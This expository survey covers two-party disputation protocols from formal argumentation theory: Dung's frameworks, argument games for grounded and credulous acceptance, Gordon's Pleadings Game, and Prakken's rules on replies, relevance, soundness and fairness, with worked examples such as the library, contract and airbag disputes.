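# Two-party disputation protocols as models of debate: moves, turns, resource limits and stopping rules

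## Arguments, attacks and a simple dispute game

A disputation protocol is a set of public rules for a dispute between a proponent, who defends a claim, and an opponent, who challenges it. The rules fix which moves are legal, when the turn passes, when the dispute ends and who has won. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built such protocols since the early 1990s, largely to describe how a reasoner with limited time should search for arguments and when the search may stop. AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge chooses between them. The judge decides the winner in AI debate, whereas the older protocols mostly derive the winner by rule from the arguments given.

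Treatises of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries describe *obligationes*, exercises in which an opponent put forward propositions one at a time and a respondent had to grant, deny or doubt each of them under fixed rules. The exercise ran until the opponent called "Cedat tempus" ("Time's up"), as Uckelman recounts in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, and the respondent's answers were then assessed. The aim was consistency, not truth; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the two sides could start from a thesis they knew to be false. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose publications of 1970 and 1971 probably began the modern study of formal dialogue, drew on these exercises. Nicholas Rescher's *Dialectics* (1977) gave the proponent and the opponent partly different moves and added a "determiner" who presides as referee or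 judge. Computer scientists took up the subject because the logics they had devised for everyday reasoning required too much computation. In *Process and Policy* (1992), Loui argued that rules of dispute suit deliberation when resources are bounded and the search for arguments is serial. Gordon's *The Pleadings Game* (1993) modelled the pleadings in a civil case as a formal game for two players, and Gerard Vreeswijk wrote about argument games in the same year. In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken dates the first published game designed for the now standard theory of argument evaluation to his 1997 work with Giovanni Sartor, and a general version of it to 1999.

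### Conclusions that later information can overturn

Someone who wants to know whether the local library is open this afternoon finds a photo online of a timetable on a library door, with opening hours for the afternoon. They can reasonably conclude that the library is open, even though the timetable could be genuine and the library shut. Such reasoning is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Unlike the conclusion of a valid deduction, this one may no longer follow once premises are added. In 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew attention to the same pattern in law. An offer and an acceptance ordinarily make a binding contract, but proof of an exceptional circumstance, such as the insanity of one party, can defeat the claim that a contract exists.

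An argument, in what follows, is a complete chain of reasons from premises to a conclusion, put forward as one unit. Four arguments about the library might come up in this order:

- **A:** The library is open, because the timetable in the photo lists hours for this afternoon.
- **B:** The library is closed, because a neighbour has just found its door locked.
- **C:** The timetable is out of date, because the photo shows last year's date at the foot of it.
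- **D:** The photo is of a different branch, because the street sign in it belongs to another part of town.

One argument attacks another when accepting the first gives a reason to reject the second. We assume neither A nor B is clearly stronger, so they attack each other. C attacks A. D attacks both A and C, because both rely on the photo showing the right library. There are five attacks in total, and none of them is on D.

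The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of attack, rebutting and undercutting. B rebuts A because it supports the opposite conclusion. C and D undercut A because they are reasons to doubt that the timetable applies to this afternoon, without being evidence that the library is closed.

### Dung's definitions

Much of the later work starts from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung ignored the internal structure of arguments and kept only the attacks between them. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a relation between members of that set. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. The library example is a graph with four points and five arrows, and the question is which arguments a reasonable person may accept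 together.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. In the library graph, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, the four single-argument sets, {B, C} and {B, D}. This condition is weak, since {C} meets it even though anyone who accepts C has no answer to D.

Dung therefore added a condition about defence. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. The library graph has four admissible sets: the empty set, {B}, {D} and {B, D}. The set {B, C} is not admissible because neither member attacks D. The set {B} is admissible only because B attacks its own attacker, A. Whether an argument may defend itself in this way will be important below.

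A preferred extension is an admissible set that no other admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one, because the empty set is always admissible and every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one preferred extension. To show this, it is enough to find one admissible set that contains the argument, without working out the rest of the extension.

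The grounded extension is the more cautious notion. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to *S*. The grounded extension is the smallest set *E* for which *F*(*E*) = *E*. In a finite framework one can build it from nothing:

- *F*(∅) = {D}, because D is the only argument without an attacker.
- *F*({D}) = {B, D}, because D attacks A, the only attacker of B.
- *F*({B, D}) = {B, D}, so the construction stops.

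Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty. Adding the four arguments one at a time shows how it differs from the preferred extensions.

| Arguments available | Preferred extensions | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} |
| A, B | {A} and {B} | empty |
| A, B, C | {B, C} | {B, C} |
| A, B, C, D | {B, D} | {B, D} |

After the neighbour's report, A and B are both credulously accepted, but neither is in the grounded extension. Someone who wants only a defensible answer can pick either, while someone who requires the grounded extension has to suspend judgement. Dung's own opening example has the same structure as the third row. Two people whose countries are at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition, and neither can win until one of them adds that the other's government is a terrorist government.

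The last two rows give the same answer about the library for different reasons. With three arguments, B stands because C removes A. When D is added, it removes C, and B stands only because D also removes A. Someone who stopped after three arguments would have reached the right answer by relying on C, which fails once D is considered.

### A game for the grounded extension

Dung summed up the principle behind the theory with an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best". Argument games apply this principle literally. In the standard game for the grounded extension, as Prakken's overview describes it, the proponent opens with the argument in dispute, and the players then take turns attacking each other's latest argument. Two restrictions apply only to the proponent. Each of the proponent's replies must strictly defeat its target, which here means attacking the target without being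 attacked by it, and the proponent may not use the same argument twice. A player with no legal move loses, so the last player to move wins.

In a dispute over B, the proponent starts by playing B, and the opponent's only possible reply is A. The proponent cannot answer with B, because that would be a repetition and B does not strictly defeat A anyway. That leaves C and D. If the proponent plays D, the opponent has no reply and the proponent wins. If the proponent plays C, the opponent answers with D, which nothing attacks, and the proponent loses. So the proponent can lose the dispute through a poor choice, even though B can be defended against anything the opponent might do.

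The proponent can also win a dispute over a claim that belongs to no admissible set. Suppose A is such a claim, and the opponent may reply with B, C or D. The proponent has no legal answer to B or D. If the opponent plays C instead, the proponent can reply with D and win by making the last move, although D attacks A, the proponent's own opening argument. The result of a single dispute under these rules is therefore a poor guide to the status of the claim.

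An argument's status depends on whether the proponent has a winning strategy for it. In *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil and Caminada represent all possible disputes over an argument as a tree, with the opening argument at the root and each branch a complete dispute. A winning strategy is a finite part of that tree that contains every legal reply by the opponent, at least one answer by the proponent to each, and only branches on which the proponent moves last. For B, it consists of the single branch B, A, D. The proponent has no winning strategy for A, because they cannot answer the opponent's replies B and D.

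In a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. To see why the proponent can win with any member, we can number the members by the step at which the construction above first admits them, so D has number 1 and B has number 2. If the opponent attacks a member, some lower-numbered member attacks the attacker, because the construction admits an argument only when earlier members defend it. The proponent replies with the lowest-numbered member that attacks the attacker. This reply strictly defeats its target, because if the target attacked it in return, a still lower-numbered member would attack the target, and the proponent would have chosen that one. The numbers of the proponent's arguments fall with every turn, so the proponent never repeats an argument, and the opponent has no move left once the proponent plays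 an argument numbered 1, if not before.

Conversely, suppose that the proponent has a winning strategy. Each of its branches ends with an argument that leaves the opponent without a reply. Since the opponent may play any attacker, this final argument has no attackers and is therefore in the grounded extension. Each attacker of the proponent's earlier arguments is attacked by some member of the grounded extension, as can be shown one turn at a time from the ends of the branches, so these arguments are members too. Repeating this step back to the root shows that the root argument is also in the grounded extension.

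The proof depends on the players having different rules. The proponent may not repeat an argument, which prevents circular defences such as B's when its only defence against A is B itself. The proponent's replies must also strictly defeat their targets, which avoids wasted moves. Modgil and Caminada explain that if the target could attack the reply, the opponent would just play the target again, and the proponent would then need a different reply anyway.

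If the opponent, rather than the proponent, is barred from repeating arguments, and the proponent's own arguments must not conflict with one another, the game tests for credulous acceptance. With only A and B, the proponent opens with A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent plays A again, and the opponent may not repeat B. The proponent wins, and would win a dispute over B in the same way. Immediate-response disputes, which have set rules for going back to earlier arguments, are also credulous games.

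If the proponent has no winning strategy in the grounded game, the argument may be either defeated or undecided. With A and B alone, the proponent has no winning strategy for either argument, and both are undecided. With all four arguments, the proponent has none for A, which has a decisive attacker. In *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher distinguish these cases by reversing the roles. The first player tries to establish that an argument is defeated, and the second that it is accepted. If neither has a winning strategy, the game is a draw and the argument is undecided. Caminada made a different change to the rules in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, so that a single game won by the proponent is enough to show that an argument belongs to the grounded extension.

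### Proof procedure, protocol and strategy

The word "game" has three uses in this literature, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

The grounded game is a proof procedure in which a single reasoner sees the whole graph and plays both sides, going back to try another reply whenever a line of play fails. Prakken calls the proponent and opponent of such games metaphors, since neither has goals or private information. Modgil and Caminada advise against programming the game as a dialogue, except for teaching. An algorithm can reach the same result without players. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues until nothing changes. In the library graph, it accepts D, rejects A and C, and then accepts B.

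In disputes between people or between AI systems, a protocol governs two real parties. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, defines a protocol as a function that takes the dialogue so far, and any background knowledge the parties must respect, and returns the set of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. Separate rules may determine whose turn it is, and further rules determine who has won. The parties need not believe what they say in public. For example, an accused person may defend a plea of innocence while knowing it to be false.

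The other large difference is that real parties introduce material during the dispute, and each may refuse to accept what the other introduces. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, gives the example of a contract dispute. The plaintiff argues that there was an offer and an acceptance, hence a contract. The defendant replies that the acceptance does not count because it came late. The plaintiff answers that a late acceptance counts if it was recognised, and that this one was. If the exchange is treated as a graph of three arguments, the plaintiff, whose last argument is unanswered, wins. But the defendant has denied that the late acceptance was recognised, and under Prakken's rules a party wins the dispute only if the other side has also conceded all the premises in play. So the dispute has no winner, although the proof procedure would have given the win to the plaintiff.

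A player's strategy selects one of the moves the protocol allows for every legal dialogue in which it is that player's turn. It is a winning strategy if the player reaches the goal in every dialogue that follows it. In the dispute over B, the rules permit both C and D as replies to A, so a preference for D is part of a player's strategy rather than the protocol. Prakken leaves advice about which move to choose out of the definition of a dialogue system, because a protocol can be fair and complete while the people using it play badly. The theorem about the grounded extension concerns what the proponent could achieve against every possible reply. Two real parties produce only one of the possible disputes, and its result is evidence about the claim only to the extent that both found the replies that mattered.

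## What a player may say in one move

Each move in the library dispute was a complete argument. A player who wanted to say that the library is closed also had to cite the neighbour who found the door locked. Vreeswijk calls this global search, because only an entire argument counts as a justification. Under what Vreeswijk calls local search, a player may justify a claim in part and extend the justification on request. The proponent could then say only that the library is closed, and mention the neighbour if the opponent asked why.

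### What each choice costs

A player who has to state complete arguments must prepare the whole chain of reasons before speaking, from the claim back to premises on which they are ready to rest, including support for steps that the other side would have accepted anyway. In return, they are hard to interrupt, because the other side can answer only with a counterargument, which may rebut or undercut the argument or contradict one of its premises. Since doubt alone does not count as a move, an opponent who suspects that the neighbour tried the wrong door, but has no evidence of it, cannot raise the suspicion.

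Protocols that allow partial arguments also let a player express doubt as a move. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005), players may claim, challenge, argue, concede and retract. A player challenges a claim, or any premise in an argument, by asking "why?", and the other player usually answers by supporting the statement or retracting it. Supporting a premise extends the earlier argument backwards by one step, so a complete argument may take several turns.

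Under Prakken's rules, an argument commits its speaker to publicly defending the conclusion and every premise, while a challenge commits the challenger to nothing. A player can therefore meet every reason with another "why?", which Prakken calls filibustering. In the 2006 review of persuasion systems, Prakken adds that proving such dialogues end is generally possible only if premises must come from a given stock, such as agreed background knowledge or the participants' own beliefs. Otherwise the protocol needs some limit on the dispute as a whole.

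An argument can also be partial because it omits a link. Someone who says that a car is safe because it has an airbag leaves out the generalisation that cars with airbags are usually safe. According to Prakken, Mackenzie's 1979 dialogue system allows this but commits the speaker to the conditional "if the car has an airbag, it is safe". It also commits the hearer, on the principle that silence implies consent. A hearer who disagrees has to say so, and can then attack the link even though the speaker never stated it.

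Whether it takes more moves to state an argument in parts than to state it whole depends on what the opponent contests. Suppose a claim rests on three premises. Stating the whole argument takes one long move. Stating it in parts takes one short move if the opponent accepts the premises, but seven moves if the opponent challenges each premise once and the proponent answers each time. Stating arguments in parts can take fewer moves when the proponent has alternative reasons for the premises. In an example from Prakken, the proponent argues for *p* from *q* and *r*, then offers two alternative reasons for *q* and one for *r*. The single reason for *r* completes two arguments. With three alternative reasons for each of three premises, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete arguments, but the players can set out all of them in 13 moves: the opening argument, three challenges and nine reasons. This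 saving matters only if the opponent can defeat enough of the alternatives to make the proponent try many of them.

Players can build arguments in parts and still reach results that agree with Dung's definitions. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* presents a model in which agents construct both the arguments and the framework during the exchange. Its soundness results cover the grounded extension, admissible sets and the ideal extension (the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension).

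Under either choice, the other side can use whatever a player says. In a diagnosis example from *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001), the proponent cites a new observation to refute the opponent's explanation. But under a rule that both players accepted at the start, the same observation also counts against a step in the proponent's own opening argument. This gives the opponent a new argument, which the opponent may not notice. Prakken says that whether a verdict should consider arguments nobody stated depends on the application, and notes that they are legally irrelevant in several civil procedures.

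### The contract dispute in both forms

In Prakken's contract dispute, the plaintiff relies on an offer and an acceptance, the defendant objects that the acceptance came late, and the plaintiff answers that the late acceptance was recognised. If each move has to be a whole argument, it must also include the rule that supports its conclusion. The three rules, in order, are that an offer and an acceptance make a contract, that a late acceptance is not an acceptance, and that a late acceptance counts if it was recognised.

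The plaintiff's reply states an exception to the rule on which the defendant relies, so it is plausible that the reply strictly defeats the defendant's argument, as the grounded game requires. The defendant has no further argument, so the plaintiff wins after three moves. To continue, the defendant would need a positive reason to think that the acceptance was not recognised, such as a letter turning it down.

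With claims, denials and concessions, the same dispute takes seven turns.

| Turn | Speaker | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | Claims that there is a contract |
| 2 | Defendant | Denies it |
| 3 | Plaintiff | Argues from the offer, the acceptance and the rule that these make a contract |
| 4 | Defendant | Concedes the offer and the rule; denies the acceptance; argues that it came late and that a late acceptance is not an acceptance |
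| 5 | Plaintiff | Concedes that it came late; denies that a late acceptance is never an acceptance; argues that a late acceptance counts if recognised, and that this one was |
| 6 | Defendant | Concedes that a recognised late acceptance counts; denies that this one was recognised |
| 7 | Plaintiff | Denies the denial |

The seven turns contain thirteen acts, if each concession counts as one. They also show where the parties agree and disagree, which the three arguments do not. By the end, the parties agree on four premises: the offer, the rule about offer and acceptance, the lateness, and the rule about recognised late acceptances. They disagree on whether there was an acceptance, whether lateness rules one out, and whether anyone recognised this one. Only the last question needs an answer from outside the dispute, because the rest of the plaintiff's case follows from that answer and the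 agreed premises.

Nobody wins under Prakken's 1998 rules because some premises remain unconceded. A player who is about to lose can force this outcome by denying a single premise, and nothing in the example requires the denial to be sincere. The version where each move is a whole argument has the opposite weakness, because the plaintiff wins by asserting that the acceptance was recognised, without having to support it.

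The 2005 protocol takes a third approach and counts an unanswered challenge against the player who has to answer it. If we read the denials in the table as challenges, the defendant is ahead, because the plaintiff supports the acceptance only with the argument from recognition, which rests on a premise the plaintiff has not defended. The same exchange can therefore favour the plaintiff, the defendant or neither, depending on whether the protocol lets a player challenge a premise and which player an unanswered challenge counts against.

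### The Pleadings Game

In Gordon's Pleadings Game, disagreement that remains at the end is a useful result. The game models pleading, the stage of a civil case before evidence is gathered and the trial is held. In this model, pleading is meant to identify the legal and factual issues for the court without deciding them. Gordon also wanted to show how fair procedure can limit a judge's discretion without reducing judgment to mechanical deduction.

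The two players are the plaintiff and the defendant, and they have four kinds of act:

- **Concede** a claim, an argument or a rebuttal. A player who concedes an argument gives up the chance to counter it.
- **Deny** a claim, or deny the other side's denial. Denying a claim is a demand for proof and does not assert the opposite. Denying a denial leaves the matter for trial and forfeits the chance to argue for it.
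- **Defend** a position by supporting a claim that the other side has denied, rebutting an argument or answering a rebuttal.
- **Declare** a rule, such as a section of a statute. The other side does not respond to the declaration itself, but may deny that the rule has legal authority.

Ten rules set out when each act is legal and how it changes the record. Players may not contradict themselves or deny what is known to follow from their own claims. They may argue for a claim only if the other side has denied it and it still bears on the main claim. On each turn they must answer every relevant open statement, but they may answer each one only once, so they have to choose their best argument.

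In Gordon's worked example, two lenders, Smith and Jones, both financed the purchase of an oil tanker. The borrower has defaulted, and the lenders disagree about who gets paid first from the sale of the ship. Smith claims to have "perfected" a security interest in the ship, a legal step that protects the interest against other creditors. Jones denies this. Smith then cites a rule from the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of US commercial law, under which a lender can perfect an interest in goods by taking possession of them. This one argument makes five claims for Jones to answer. Jones denies two of them, that a ship counts as goods and that Smith possesses it. Jones also argues that the Ship Mortgage Act requires the lender to file a statement, which Smith has not done.

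Smith replies that the Code takes precedence because it is newer than the Ship Mortgage Act. Jones answers that the Act is federal law, which outranks even newer state law, and Smith concedes the point. When neither side has anything relevant left to answer, six statements remain at issue. They include Smith's main claim, whether Smith possesses the ship and whether the statement was filed, but not which law ranks higher. The game is a draw and the case goes to trial. In the simple trial game that Gordon adds, the court may rule only on issues that the parties have raised, and it begins with those that could make the others irrelevant. If it finds that Smith does not possess the ship, Smith loses and the court need not interpret the Act.

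Unlike Prakken's contract example, the game also penalizes denial by barring a player who has denied a claim from using it later in their own arguments. Gordon intends this rule to discourage obstinacy, but acknowledges that no formal rule can detect good faith. The rule also applies to a player who honestly doubted a claim until the other side convinced them.

To enforce such rules, a referee must be able to tell what follows from a player's claims. Full logical consequence would be too hard to compute, and would bind players to consequences that nobody had noticed. Gordon uses a weaker relation, under which a statement is known to follow only if one can reach it by chaining arguments already on the record. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the record. A player who wants to use a new argument must do the harder work of finding it, and must supply a proof that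 the referee can check quickly. The player does not have to show that the argument's premises are consistent, because the other side must prove any inconsistency.

### Limiting the reasoning inside one argument

A protocol that asks for whole arguments also has to settle how much reasoning a single argument may contain. In the usual account based on classical logic, an argument is a pair (Δ, *φ*), where Δ is a set of premises and *φ* is a conclusion, and it must meet three conditions:

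- Δ entails *φ*.
- Δ is consistent.
- No smaller set of premises contained in Δ entails *φ*.

D'Agostino and Modgil, in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, object that agents with limited resources cannot feasibly check the second and third conditions, even in propositional logic. Gordon had faced a similar problem, because finding all the minimal arguments for a claim is NP-complete. He therefore required only that neither party had already put forward a smaller argument for the same claim.

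D'Agostino and Modgil drop both checks and leave the other player to expose inconsistent premises. Their arguments separate the premises a speaker accepts as true from those the speaker supposes for the sake of argument. If a plaintiff's premises conflict, the defendant can suppose them all and derive a contradiction without committing to any of them. In place of the minimality check, the rules of proof exclude premises that are obviously redundant because they share no vocabulary with the conclusion or the other premises.

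That leaves the first condition, since working out whether premises entail a conclusion can take too long. D'Agostino and Modgil therefore illustrate their approach with intelim trees, a proof system that measures the depth of an argument. Depth is the number of temporary suppositions a reasoner has to hold at once, where each supposition splits the reasoning into a case in which some statement is true and a case in which it is false. For example, say we know that an acceptance came by letter or by telephone. If we also know that it did not come by telephone, we can conclude without any supposition that it came by letter, so this argument has depth 0. If we know instead that a letter would be binding and that a telephone call would be too, we can conclude that the acceptance is binding. But we have to consider both the case in which it came by letter and the case in which it did not, so this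 argument has depth 1. Harder arguments require splitting these cases further.

Constructing arguments is tractable for any fixed depth, and the reasoner can infer more with each increase in depth. D'Agostino and Modgil prove that frameworks limited to arguments up to a given depth still satisfy the standard rationality conditions, such as that the conclusions a reasoner accepts together are consistent. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) presents a game between a proponent and an opponent for their account of argument, which uses only a finite part of the full framework.

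The bound applies to each argument separately and does not limit how many arguments the players may exchange, but it does affect which attacks they can find. If deriving a contradiction from the proponent's premises takes two nested suppositions, an opponent limited to one cannot expose it. The premises may then survive the dispute, although an opponent who can use two could defeat them.

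## Replies, turns and changes of opinion

An opponent who has found a decisive attack still needs an opportunity to make it. Whether they get one depends on the protocol's rules about replies and turns. Prakken draws three choices about these rules from the version of *Process and Policy* that Loui published in 1998:

- In a unique-reply protocol, each move may receive only one reply in the whole dispute. In a multi-reply protocol, a player may come back later and try another.
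- In a unique-move protocol, the turn passes after every move. In a multi-move protocol, a player may make several moves first.
- In an immediate-reply protocol, the turn passes as soon as the speaker has become the winning side. Otherwise the speaker may carry on and add to a lead.

Existing systems combine these choices differently. Mackenzie's 1979 system allows one move per turn and one reply per move. Gordon's Pleadings Game allows many moves in a turn but only one answer to each statement. Walton and Krabbe's 1995 system allows alternative replies within a turn, but players must answer everything in the preceding turn immediately and cannot revisit an earlier answer.

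If a decision is urgent, a limit of one reply is useful because, as Prakken notes, it makes the players use their strongest arguments first. If the quality of the result matters more than speed, it is better to let players try alternative replies, so that they do not lose the dispute through one poor choice.

### Computing the current opinion

The current opinion is the verdict on the disputed claim that follows from the arguments given so far. Loui computed it by applying a logic to everything the players had said, and most of his protocols required each move to change it. Prakken computes it from the pattern of replies instead. Every move after the first answers one earlier move by the other player, so the dispute forms a tree with the opening move at the root. A reply either attacks its target, with a challenge or a counterargument, or surrenders to it, with a concession or a retraction.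 Each move other than a surrender then has one of two statuses:

- A move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out.
- Otherwise it is *out*.

A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. We find the current opinion by starting at the ends of the branches and working back to the root. The proponent is winning if the opening move is in; otherwise the opponent is. The statuses in a finite dispute can be assigned in exactly one way. An endless chain of attacks would allow two, since either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered moves could be in.

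### The airbag dialogue

In Prakken's standard example, Paul says that his car is safe and Olga doubts it. The table follows the version in his *Computational Argumentation* (2025) and shows the current opinion after each move.

| Move | Speaker | What the speaker does | Move answered | Who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul | Claims that his car is safe | – | Paul |
| 2 | Olga | Asks why | 1 | Olga |
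| 3 | Paul | Argues that it is safe because it has an airbag | 2 | Paul |
| 4 | Olga | Concedes that it has an airbag | 3 | Paul |
| 5 | Olga | Argues that it is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause | 3 | Olga |
| 6 | Paul | Concedes that newspapers have reported this | 5 | Olga |
| 7 | Paul | Argues that the reports prove nothing, because newspapers are unreliable on technical matters | 5 | Paul |
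| 8 | Olga | Argues that the car is not safe, because its top speed is very high | 3 | Olga |
| 9 | Paul | Retracts the claim that the car is safe | 2 | Olga |

After move 7, Paul is winning. Nobody has answered move 7, so it is in and move 5 is out. Move 5 is the only attack on move 3, so move 3 is in, which puts move 2 out and move 1 in. Move 8 is a new attack on move 3. It puts move 3 out, move 2 in and move 1 out, so Olga takes the lead without having defended the newspapers.

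Moves 4 and 6 leave the current opinion unchanged because a player can concede a premise without conceding the argument. The car may have an airbag and still be unsafe. Under the 2025 definition, an argument counts as surrendered only when the other player concedes its conclusion. If conceding the airbag had counted as surrendering move 3, that move would have been in permanently, and neither of Olga's counterarguments could have changed the result.

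If every move had to reverse the current opinion, moves 4, 6 and 9 would be illegal. Paul and Olga would alternate through the remaining six moves and reach the same verdict, but they could not record what they agree on, and Paul could not admit defeat. A unique-reply rule would do more harm, because it would exclude move 8, Olga's second attack on move 3. Unless she could answer Paul's point about newspapers, she would lose even though she had a good argument left to make.

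### Relevant moves

Under Prakken's notion of relevance, an attack must still change the status of the opening move, but a surrender (a concession or retraction) is relevant if an attack on the same point would have changed that status. At move 4, for instance, Olga could have asked how Paul knew that the car had an airbag. That challenge would have put move 3 out, so her concession is relevant. Moves 6 and 9 pass the same test, and all nine moves are legal.

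In the protocol that uses this rule, the turn always belongs to the player who is losing. Once an attack puts a player ahead, nothing more they could say would be relevant, so the turn must pass for the dispute to continue. A turn therefore consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack.

A move that is irrelevant now may become relevant later. Suppose that Paul does not give up at move 9 but answers Olga's original "why?" with a second reason, say the car's good brakes. This puts him ahead again. Olga may now attack the argument about brakes, but she cannot defend the newspapers, because while move 8 stands, the airbag argument is defeated whether or not the newspapers are reliable. If Olga defeats the argument about brakes, Paul may then answer move 8 by pointing out that people can drive a fast car slowly. This revives the airbag argument, so Olga may again defend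 the newspapers.

Under the relevance rule, players can still try alternatives and postpone answers, sometimes indefinitely, but every attack bears on the result. Prakken shows that without the rule, a player may concede an argument's conclusion and then attack its premise, or attack an argument that the other side has already abandoned.

The rule tests only a move's effect on the tree, not its content. An argument that someone owes you 50,000 dollars because the earth is round would pass. Filibustering would also pass, since asking "why?" reverses the current opinion just as a good counterargument does. The rule also excludes some reasonable tactics, because speakers must specify what each move answers. In Prakken's example, a witness testifies that a suspect was at home with them on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer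 holiday, and only then whether all students are away at that time. The first two questions do not attack anything the witness has said, and they would lose their force if the prosecutor had to announce their purpose.

Another drawback is that players cannot make several attacks in one turn. Olga could not have mentioned the top speed straight after the newspaper reports, because move 5 had already put her ahead. This is awkward in settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers cannot answer each other immediately.

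Prakken defines weak relevance for such settings. A winning part is a portion of the tree that is enough to explain why the current winner is ahead. If the winner has made two independent attacks and either would be enough, there are two winning parts. An attack is weakly relevant if it creates a winning part for the speaker or removes one of the other player's. Speakers may continue after taking the lead, although the other player may interrupt. Olga could then make moves 5 and 8 together, and Paul would have to answer both to regain the lead. The stricter rule would allow him neither answer, because neither would reverse the current opinion by itself.

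Prakken's 2025 text also applies a much more rigid protocol, devised by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in 2003, to Paul and Olga's disagreement. Each move largely determines the next, and players may assert or accept a claim only if their own information supports it to a set standard. Prakken tries four combinations of standards and sources of information. The resulting dialogues last between two and seven moves, and none includes developed arguments from both sides. They are certain to end, which is useful when time is short. Some of the rigidity comes from these standards rather than from the rules about replies, and Prakken notes that the protocol would be much more liberal without the standards.

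### Information that arrives during the dispute

A player may fail to make a good reply because they did not think of it in time. They may also have had no chance to make it, because the information it needs came up only later. In 2001, Prakken studied disputes in which the players add information as they go. The information base at any stage contains the arguments stated so far, any that the players accepted at the start and, in some applications, further arguments that follow from these. A natural rule is that a player wins when the other player is to move and has no legal move using the information base. Prakken asks whether protocols with this rule have two properties:

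- A protocol is *sound* if, whenever the proponent wins, the opening argument is provable from the information base, for example by a winning strategy in the grounded game.
- A protocol is *fair* if, whenever a finite winning strategy makes the opening argument provable from the information base, the proponent can go on to win as long as nobody adds information.

Prakken's formal definition of fairness applies only to the first stage at which the argument becomes provable. For his repaired protocol, he proves the stronger version given here, which applies at every stage.

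A protocol can also have both properties by definition, if the winner is determined by applying a logic to everything the players have said. Gordon and Loui took this approach. Prakken objects that the reasoning then has to be done twice, once in the dispute and again to find the winner. People using a system for teaching or mediation may also find the result hard to follow. If only the information matters, there is little reason to regulate replies, because the players could just as well say whatever they like.

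Unique-reply protocols are not sound under the natural rule. In the diagnosis example from the previous section, the opponent has already made the one reply allowed to the opening argument, so they cannot use the attack that the proponent's new observation makes possible. The proponent therefore wins, even though the information no longer supports the opening argument.

Backtracking protocols are less strict, letting players return to earlier moves on the current line of the dispute, but not to lines they have left. Prakken gives an example in symbols where this is not enough. The following dispute has the same structure, and we assume that each argument defeats the one it answers.

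1. **Proponent:** Anna was at work on Monday, because her calendar says so.
2. **Opponent:** She was not, because Ben was there and did not see her.
3. **Proponent:** Ben was not there, because Carl saw him in town.
4. **Opponent:** Carl is mistaken, because the door log shows Ben coming in.
5. **Proponent,** answering move 2 again: Ben must have missed Anna, because the door log shows her coming in too.
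6. **Opponent:** The door log proves nothing, because it is from another week.

Move 6 defeats move 5, but it also helps the proponent. If the log is from another week, it is no evidence against Carl, so his report stands, Ben was not there, and nothing is left to contradict the calendar. To win, the proponent only has to use the opponent's point about the log against move 4. But the proponent abandoned the line containing move 4 by making move 5, and the current line consists of moves 1, 2, 5 and 6. A backtracking protocol therefore forbids the reply, and the proponent cannot win without new information. If both players had known from the start that the log was from another week, the proponent could have said so immediately after move 4.

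This example also shows that Loui's and Prakken's ways of computing the current opinion can disagree. After move 6, the opening move is out in the tree of replies, but a logic applied to everything the players have said would accept it.

Prakken's repaired protocol lets a player answer any earlier move by the other side, on any line, if the answer is relevant. In the example, the proponent may now answer move 4. This puts move 3 in, move 2 out and move 1 in, and the opponent has no reply. Disputes may be less focused because players can jump between lines, but Prakken accepts this for the sake of fairness.

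He proves that the repaired protocol is sound and fair. For soundness, suppose the proponent has won. The opening move is then in, so every attack on it is out, which means the proponent has answered each attack with a move that is in. The same applies to the attacks on those answers, and so on to the ends of the branches. Together, the answers form a winning strategy. The information base cannot contain an attack that they fail to cover, because the opponent could make that attack and reverse the current opinion, and the opponent has no legal move left.

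To show fairness, suppose the proponent has a finite winning strategy and follows it from now on. The opponent can delay by attacking other arguments the proponent made earlier. Each such attack puts its target out, and the proponent's later moves never bring it back in. There are only finitely many of these targets, so the opponent must eventually respond to the strategy itself and lose.

These proofs cover disputes in which the players exchange whole arguments, make one move per turn and never withdraw anything. In his 2005 paper, Prakken extends the analysis to challenges and to turns with several moves. For finite disputes without surrenders, he shows that the proponent is currently winning exactly when the defended arguments justify the claim, provided the players have stated every relevant counterargument that follows from what they have said.

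Adding another sensible rule can make a protocol unfair. Suppose the proponent supports a premise with a statement *s*, the opponent challenges *s*, and the proponent supports the premise in a different way instead. Later, the only reply that would save the proponent's case relies on *s* being false. A rule against contradicting oneself forbids this reply until the proponent retracts *s*, but the relevance rule forbids the retraction because nothing in the dispute still depends on *s*.

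### Debates with more than two participants

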